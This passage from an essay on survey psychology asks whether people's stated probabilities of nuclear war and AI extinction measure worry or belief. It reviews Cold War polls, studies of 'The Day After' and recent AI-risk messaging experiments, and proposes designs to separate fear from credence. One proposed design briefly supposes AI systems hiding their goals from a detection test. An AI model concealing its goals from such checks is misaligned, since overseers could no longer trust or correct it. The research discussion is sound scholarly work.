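These answers are hard to explain as worry expressed as a probability, especially in some groups. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war relatively likely but didn't report being worried about it, apparently because they expected to live through it. In a preliminary study by Hamilton and colleagues, people whom the researchers called hedonists thought war highly probable but were only moderately worried, and enjoyed themselves while they could. The "disarmists", who wanted to get rid of the weapons, worried most.

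Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman found a similar division among American high school seniors surveyed between 1975 and 1984. According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, they split "nuclear anxiety" into two parts because the answers followed two patterns. "Nuclear concern" meant worrying often about nuclear war, while "nuclear despair," despite its name, meant expecting nuclear or biological annihilation.

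Worry and expectation were somewhat related, though. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of 116 Americans, found signs that people's emotional response depended partly on how likely they thought war was and whether they believed citizens could help prevent it. This fits the reaction account, in which belief causes worry, but the sample was small and better educated than the country as a whole.

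People's savings are one way to check whether they meant their answers. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. Someone who believed that would have less reason to save for old age. In telephone surveys in 1990, people who professed more fear that nuclear war was likely were less likely to be saving. Perhaps they saved less because they really expected war. But gloomy people may save less for other reasons, and "fear that war is likely" mixes worry with expectation.

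Psychologists now distinguish worry from expectation more carefully. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, class the perceived likelihood of nuclear war as a belief and worry about it as a feeling. They found 256 relevant articles published since the Cold War, but there is still little sign of a coordinated field.

### A frightening film

In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and the misery that follows. Dozens of research teams studied the film's effects, many by questioning people before and after the broadcast.

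Fiske's review found that the film frightened and depressed viewers and made some, especially the less educated, more worried about nuclear war. The emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks. Yet the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was.

If people had been reporting their worry as a probability, their estimates should have gone up. The estimates should also have gone up if fear raises the belief itself, as the distortion account holds. The availability heuristic should have raised them too, because viewers had just spent an evening watching a detailed depiction of nuclear war.

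The researchers' questions were sensitive enough to detect other changes in belief. After the film, people became much more pessimistic about food, medical care, shelters and their own chances of survival. The film, which was about the aftermath of a war, contained information, or at least vivid claims, about all of these, but it gave little reason to think that a war was coming. Viewers seem to have changed their beliefs about the aftermath but not their estimates of the probability of war, although they were more afraid.

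This is puzzling given Johnson and Tversky's experiment, in which a short, sad story raised people's estimates of deaths from unrelated causes. One possible explanation is that viewers knew why they felt bad. The network, the government and the newspapers had warned for weeks that the film would be upsetting, and moods tend to affect judgement less when people can identify the source. Another possible explanation is that Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for decades and had settled views about its likelihood, whereas few people have a settled view of how many Americans die in fires each year.

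Many of the studies were unpublished conference papers, some used only a classroom of students, and people chose whether to watch. People who hadn't watched also thought more about nuclear war afterwards, probably because of the publicity, so comparing them with viewers could hide an effect. But comparisons of the same people before and after would not have this problem, and an earlier film had similar emotional effects. In a study from around 1970, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war.

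### What do 40 years without nuclear war prove?

Whether the pessimists were wrong, given that nuclear war never came, depends on how high their estimates were.

If the risk of nuclear war is a constant 10% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Forty years without a nuclear war are therefore about 45 times as likely at 1% as at 10%, so such a record is strong evidence against the higher figure. It is only weak evidence against 1%, because at a yearly risk of 0.1% the chance would be 96%, only about 1.4 times as high.

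*What Are the Odds* (2013) argues that classical statistics is no use with so little data and turns to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person assigns a degree of belief to each possibility and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1% equally plausible would, after 40 years of peace, give them probabilities of about 1%, 41% and 58%. Those years would nearly rule out the 10% risk but leave both lower figures plausible.

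The average answer in Pittsburgh does well on this test. If people there had about 40 years left to live, a one in three chance of war in their lifetime implies a yearly risk of almost exactly 1%. The Chicago average implies 1.7%. Both estimates make peace over those 40 years at least as likely as war.

The risk surely varied from year to year, and most of it may have come from a few crises. If the missile crisis had Kennedy's odds and all the other years were perfectly safe, the chance of 40 peaceful years would still have been only 50% to 67%, the same as with the Chicago and Pittsburgh estimates. Kennedy's odds are compatible with what happened, since he thought peace at least as likely as war. But there can't have been many crises as dangerous as he thought this one was, because the chance of getting through ten of them without war would have been between 0.1% and 1.7%.

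A large enough war would also have left few people to look back on it. If the yearly risk of war were 10%, war would break out within 40 years in 98.5% of possible histories. If it killed nine tenths of the people who would otherwise have looked back, about 13% of all those looking back, across all the histories, would have seen 40 years of peace, compared with 1.5% if it killed no one. With a yearly risk of 1% and the same share of deaths, 95% would have seen peace. Seeing peace would then be only about seven times more likely with the lower risk, instead of 45 times. If war killed everyone, all the people looking back would have seen peace whatever the risk had been, which is why extinction forecasts are impossible to score.

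Philosophers disagree about whether to count observers in this way. Someone alive in 1950 could reasonably object that they were much more likely to live until 1990 if the risk was low, so their survival is some evidence of low risk, even though they couldn't have learned that the risk was high if they had died.

The dispute matters little for most Cold War forecasts. The Harvard Gazette mentions an estimate that a war in 1962 would have killed 100 million people. The world population was then about three billion, so many people would have survived to see that Kennedy's fears had come true. Snow predicted only that some bombs would go off, which could have meant an accident that destroyed one city and left nearly everyone else alive to notice.

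### Which estimates were defensible?

Snow's estimate is the hardest to defend. If "certainty" means at least 95%, a decade without an explosion had at most a 5% chance. His warning was conditional on the failure to reach an agreement, and in 1963 the main nuclear powers except France agreed to stop testing above ground. But they kept testing underground and building bombs, and China joined the arms race, so most of what he feared about it came true without the explosions. Bertrand Russell made a similarly conditional prediction in 1950. According to UnHerd (2021), he predicted that unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would wipe itself out, fall back into barbarism or unite under a world government.

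A commenter on *Wasn't Attlee wrong?* points out that close calls during the Cold War suggest a significant chance of disaster, but the British prime minister Clement Attlee had predicted a near-certainty. Snow also went from a significant chance to a near-certainty, which could be explained by fear, overconfidence in a statistical argument, or a wish to alarm the audience. We can't tell which from his speech alone.

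Kennedy's odds are easier to defend based on what he knew. There were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and most of his advisers had urged him to bomb them and then invade. Decades later, Soviet veterans revealed that the island had also held nine tactical nuclear missiles for use against an invasion, and that commanders there could fire them without asking Moscow. Morgan writes that historians now partly credit luck for the peaceful outcome. Kennedy didn't know about the tactical missiles, so they can't justify his estimate, but they make it harder to dismiss as a product of fear during the crisis.

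The public's estimates of the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes, a third to a half, were high but also defensible, given how many weapons existed. They show little sign of fear, since the people who gave them were mostly calm.

Low estimates deserve the same scrutiny. The people Hamilton and colleagues called romanticists believed that fundamental human goodness would prevent a nuclear war, and they reported little anxiety. The peace that followed doesn't show they were right, because the risk could have been 1% a year and they could have been lucky. In April 1963, an unusually low 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, perhaps because the Cuban missile crisis had shown that both leaders would back away from war. But the crisis had also shown how close they could come to war by mistake, and someone who took that lesson from it might well have given a higher estimate afterward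 than before.

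## How could a study separate worry from expectation?

Cold War researchers found survivalists who expected a nuclear war without worrying much about it. But the researchers had mostly asked people what they felt and expected, so they couldn't tell how one affected the other. To find out whether worry changes a stated probability, researchers have to change either people's worry or the evidence they're given, then see how their other answers change.

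### What goes into an answer

Let *N* be the number a person states and *C* the credence they hold. It is convenient to put both on a scale of powers of ten, so that 1 in 10 counts as −1 and 1 in 1,000 as −3. Suppose that

*N* = *aC* + *bW* + *F* + *e*,

where *W* is worry, *F* is the effect of the response format, and *e* is noise, such as rounding or a slip of the mouse. Worry depends on credence and on temperament, *U*:

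*W* = *cC* + *U*.

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are the strengths of the effects. If *b* is zero, worry has no influence on the number, and if *a* is zero, the number depends on credence only through worry. The format effect can be very large. *F* changed by almost six when college graduates' median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million on the "1 in X" form.

Under both the evidence account and the reaction account, *b* is zero. They differ over *c* because the belief itself causes the worry only under the reaction account. Under the substitution account, *a* is zero and *b* is not. The distortion account needs another equation because, under that account, feeling changes the credence. If *E* is the credence a person would reach from the evidence alone, we could write *C* = *E* + *dU*, where *d* is above zero for people whose fear raises their estimates and below zero for people who play a danger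 down.

Replacing *W* in the first equation gives

*N* = (*a* + *bc*)*C* + *bU* + *F* + *e*.

Credence now affects the stated probability in two ways, directly and by causing worry, and a survey can't separate the two effects. The effect of worry, *b*, appears by itself only as the coefficient of *U*. So to measure it, researchers need differences in worry that don't come from differences in credence.

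### A correlation of 0.5 from nothing

Suppose that worry has no effect at all on the number. Let worry be *C* + *U* and the stated number *C* + *e*, where credence, temperament and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The two answers share only *C*, so their covariance is 1. Each answer has a variance of 2, and the correlation is

1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

That correlation is higher than most correlations between worry and judged likelihood in health research. A pollster who found it might well wrongly conclude that frightened people inflate their estimates.

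Suppose instead that the number is only worry plus noise, and that people answer carelessly, so the noise has a variance of 6. The covariance is 2, the variance of the number is 8, and the correlation is 2 / (√2 × √8), which is again 0.5.

Statistical controls would only partly separate worry from expectation. Researchers could measure something related to credence, such as how many of the arguments a person finds convincing. If this measure equals *C* plus an error with a variance of 1, then among people with the same score, the correlation between worry and number in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Some correlation remains because people with the same score still differ in credence. A researcher who controlled for beliefs in this way would report an effect of worry that didn't exist.

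### Asking the same people several times

Researchers can learn more by asking each person for the probability in several ways and averaging the answers, which cancels much of the noise. In the first example, the average approaches *C*, and its correlation with worry rises toward 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the second, the average approaches worry, and the correlation rises toward 1.

| | Number is credence plus noise | Number is worry plus noise |
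|---|---|---|
| Correlation between number and worry | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with the noise averaged out | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between number and temperament | 0.00 | 0.35 |

If the correlation stayed well below 1 after careful averaging, people couldn't simply be reporting their worry. A correlation close to 1 would be less informative, because it would also appear if people hardly differed in temperament and everyone's worry therefore followed their credence.

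The seemingly easier test in the bottom row assumes that temperament and credence are independent. Anxious people may have noticed different evidence, in which case temperament would be related to the probability they state even if worry played no part.

Asking in several formats would also show which differences between people are stable. Researchers could ask for a percentage one week and for "1 in X" the next. In a third week they could ask whether extinction is more or less likely than flipping five heads in a row (about 3%) or ten (about 0.1%), so that people didn't have to produce a number. The questions should be a week apart because people who remember their last answer will try to match it. If the same people gave the higher answers every time, they would have at least a stable sense of how likely extinction is relative to what others think. If people's ranking changed a lot each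 week, most of the variation would be noise, and it would matter little whether worry contributed to it.

A stable order could still reflect stable worry. Changing the format alters *F* but not *C* or *W*, so it can't show which of those two the number depends on.

### Changing the feeling but not the evidence

A direct way to estimate the effect of feeling is to frighten a random half of the participants without telling them anything about AI. This is difficult because, as *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows, people who learn one thing about a scenario also revise their beliefs about its other features. For example, people who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their minds about where it is. Likewise, someone who reads a frightening article about AI may infer that journalists have found something out.

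Even a speaker's tone carries information. Researchers could have an actor read the same script calmly to one group and in a shaking voice to another, but listeners could reasonably take the shaking voice as a sign that the speaker believes the script.

Johanna Roniger's experiment with fearful, hopeful and mixed articles is the closest anyone has come to this design for AI. Roniger asked the 1,200 participants what emotions they had felt and how risky and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and concluded that fear was the main reason the frightening article raised perceptions of risk. But the same pattern would appear if the article had changed readers' beliefs and those beliefs had then frightened them. When asked about this on a forum, Roniger agreed that the articles differed in more than emotion and gave that as the reason for measuring what readers felt.

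Researchers could frighten people with something unrelated to AI, such as a film about shark attacks. The film contains no information about AI, so if it raised the stated probability of an AI catastrophe, fear would be the cause. Researchers could also calm people with a breathing exercise. Either way, they would have to check that people's fear had changed, since unpleasant pictures and imagined market crashes have sometimes failed to frighten people.

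These studies would also need many participants. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the five extinction studies, reports that Americans' estimates for this century had standard deviations of 21 and 27 percentage points in two samples. With that much variation, a study needs roughly 750 to 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in the averages, so a null result from 50 students would be very weak evidence of no difference.

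The design could also miss a real effect of worry, because it tests whether fear of sharks changes estimates about AI, and most people who worry about AI are afraid of AI itself. If that fear affects their estimates but unrelated fear doesn't, the film would have no effect and the researchers would wrongly conclude that worry has no influence.

### Telling people where their mood comes from

A method from the early 1980s avoids this problem by leaving the feeling alone and changing what people think caused it. Schwarz and Clore, who devised it, describe the experiment in *Mood as Information* (2003). They asked each student to sit in a small, dark, soundproofed room and describe a happy or sad event from their own life in detail. They had told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Everyone then rated how satisfied they were with life.

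Students who had described a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, but the drop was much smaller if they could blame the room for their mood. Both groups had recalled something sad, so the memory alone didn't explain the low ratings. The ratings also depended on whether students took the feeling as a sign of how their lives were going. Happy moods didn't show this pattern, perhaps because people feel less need to explain them.

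In a second experiment, interviewers telephoned students on the first sunny days of spring or during a spell of rain. Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had begun by asking about the weather. The original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, had only 61 participants in person and 84 by telephone.

These results have since been challenged. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* (2019) reports that a major attempt to reproduce the key finding failed. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) had also counted two later weather studies as failed replications, but then acknowledged that their designs differed from the original. In a footnote on his blog, Data Colada, he records Norbert Schwarz's objection that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not the weather. The objection is fair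 because a study that finds no effect of rain on satisfaction has no mood effect that participants could attribute to the weather, so it can't test misattribution. For the same reason, those studies can't support the misattribution result, and anyone who used the method to study beliefs about AI would first have to show that it works.

Gasper and Clore have already applied it to risk in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998). They report that people low in trait anxiety gave lower risk estimates after attributing their anxiety to something irrelevant, but people high in trait anxiety did not. The high-anxiety group seem to have still treated the feeling as informative because it was how they usually felt. In a later experiment, attributing anxiety to an irrelevant source lowered both groups' estimates when participants assumed that the judgement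 should be based on facts rather than feelings.

To test this for AI, researchers could give all participants the same alarming article and tell half of them that the lighting in the room makes many people uneasy. Both groups would have the same evidence and, at first, the same fear. If the group told about the lighting gave lower probabilities, people must have been using their fear as a guide. The study should also include a version that asks participants to rely only on facts. Otherwise, the most anxious people might show no effect, for the reason that Gasper and Clore found.

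The method may work less well for fear of AI than for a vague low mood. Schwarz and Clore point out that anger and fear, unlike a bad mood, are about something. So someone who has just read that AI may kill their children is unlikely to attribute their fear to the light bulbs.

### Changing the evidence but not the feeling

The opposite experiment gives people a reason to change their credence, but one too dull to affect their emotions. Suppose everyone reads a neutral account of the dangers of AI, and half also read a technical paragraph about a test that reliably catches AI systems hiding their goals. If the paragraph is convincing, the probability of catastrophe they state should fall under every account except substitution, under which it should fall only if they feel calmer.

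The paragraph shouldn't contain a probability, because participants could anchor on it. Researchers should use a real reassuring test result or, if they invent one, tell participants afterwards that it was made up.

If the reaction account is right, someone who concludes that extinction is less likely should soon begin to feel relieved. That would be a finding, not a fault in the experiment, as long as the researchers measured worry too. They could ask about worry immediately and again a few days later, to see whether the stated probability fell before the worry did. Each participant should answer either the probability question or the worry question at a given time, because someone who has just written "2%" may feel obliged to say they aren't worried.

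The table gives invented medians for an experiment that combines these designs, in which all participants read the neutral account. It shows the medians expected under each explanation of the stated number if that explanation alone were true.

| What else the group gets | Evidence | Distortion | Substitution | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A frightening film about sharks | 10% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
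| The film, and a reminder that it leaves people uneasy | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| A dull, reassuring fact about AI | 5%, same worry | 5%, same worry | 10%, same worry | 5%, less worry |

The film tests whether feeling affects the stated probability. The dull fact then distinguishes distortion from substitution, and reaction from evidence. Asking some groups about an earlier deadline would further test for substitution.

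Real results would be harder to interpret. If the film raised the median from 10% to 12%, that could mean fear had a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people. Defensive minimization by some people could also offset a rise among others, so researchers should compare the spread of the answers as well as the median. If the median stayed at 10% but the film produced more answers of 1% and more of 40%, researchers shouldn't conclude that fear made no difference.

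### Why behaviour is a poor test

People often judge whether someone believes a stated probability by what that person does. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) treats this combination as a puzzle about public opinion. A reader of AI Impacts drew a stronger conclusion from a different survey, guessing that people state higher figures than they believe. The reader reasoned that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

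Checking stated probabilities against behaviour assumes that belief drives behaviour. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when people's feelings about a risk conflict with their assessment of it, they often act on the feelings. In the model, behaviour would then depend on both *C* and *W*, as a stated probability does, but with more weight on *W*. A voter who sincerely gives extinction a 20% chance but feels no fear would do nothing about it, while a terrified voter who gives it 1% might march in the street. If we used behaviour to check their numbers, we would wrongly conclude that the first voter was lying and that the second thought extinction was more likely than 1%.

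Experiments by Coleman and colleagues give a more direct reason for doubt. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. Half had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so more people now thought extinction likely enough, by their own standard, to come first. Yet when they chose between preventing extinction and spending on things like health care and schools, their priorities hardly moved, from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3. If people's priorities don't follow from the likelihoods they state, even when a researcher puts the two side by side, we can't infer the likelihoods from the priorities.

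Money is a better incentive for ordinary forecasts. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a study in which more than 2,800 Americans predicted economic statistics, and some could earn $2 for a correct answer. The payment gave anyone exaggerating to make a political point a reason to stop. Researchers could use this incentive because the statistics came out soon afterwards, but nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction.

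A person who expects extinction could instead take money now and promise to repay it only if humanity survives. Suppose the loan is $100 for ten years and the ordinary interest rate is 4%. Someone certain of survival should agree to repay up to $148. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should agree to repay up to about $164, since one time in ten they won't have to. But someone certain of survival would also agree to repay up to $163 if they were willing to borrow at 5%. So a person who accepts the higher repayment may give extinction a 10% chance, or may just need the cash slightly more than other people do.

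### What three studies of AI changed

Researchers have run several studies of warnings about AI, and three come close to the designs above. The largest is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which included three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

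The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had set out to test whether the headlines made people take immediate harms less seriously, and found no consistent sign of this.

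The capability question asked how likely it was that AI would cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately in the later studies, on scales from 1 to 10. None of these three ratings is a probability or a measure of worry. Yet people have read them as worry. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried about present risks". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines increased "concern".

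Random assignment shows that the headlines caused the change, but not whether they did so through information, images or fear.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants stated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then stated the probability again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

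Some of that movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their numbers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who answered with buttons gave lower probabilities to begin with. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did poorly at raising the probability of doom, but participants rated it the third most "compelling". A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* defended that rating on the grounds that the 

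decoy is a good argument that AI will make music.

The other results are weak evidence against fear as the explanation. An argument from expert opinion did worst, but it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, so people who had started above 5% may have moved towards that figure. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their probabilities and only 7 raised them. Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand raised estimates most, ahead of those about AI as a rival species. A rival species sounds more frightening, but AI Impacts didn't ask how anyone felt, so we don't know whether participants thought so. All the arguments were meant to change participants' evidence, but nobody checked whether their feelings changed too.

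The physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, the main speaker, ran the survey at the Harvard event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both before and after. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answers.

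People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29), which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. This is weak evidence, since a person can grow more confident because they heard a good argument, because others in the room seemed to agree, or because they now feel strongly. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about worry, so we can't tell from their data which of these happened.

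They also had no comparison group that spent an hour on another subject. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of American and Dutch participants, has the same gap, because everyone in it received a warning. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers just from being asked twice. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the event, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured rise would be too large. Soares was also presenting his own book, so he was measuring the effect of his own argument.

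Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* offers some reassurance about the pressure on the audience to agree with the speaker, but only for online studies. They told some of their more than 12,000 participants what the researchers hoped to find, and this made no difference to the results of five political science experiments. But answering a stranger's questionnaire at home is not much like answering a poll, even an anonymous one, in front of a speaker who has just told you that AI will kill everyone.

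Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could test worry and expectation separately with a few additions. All participants could estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, and half could also say how worried they are about AI. Another group could read equally alarming headlines about something else, such as shark attacks. If those readers also gave a higher chance of AI killing everyone, fear must explain part of the AI headlines' effect.
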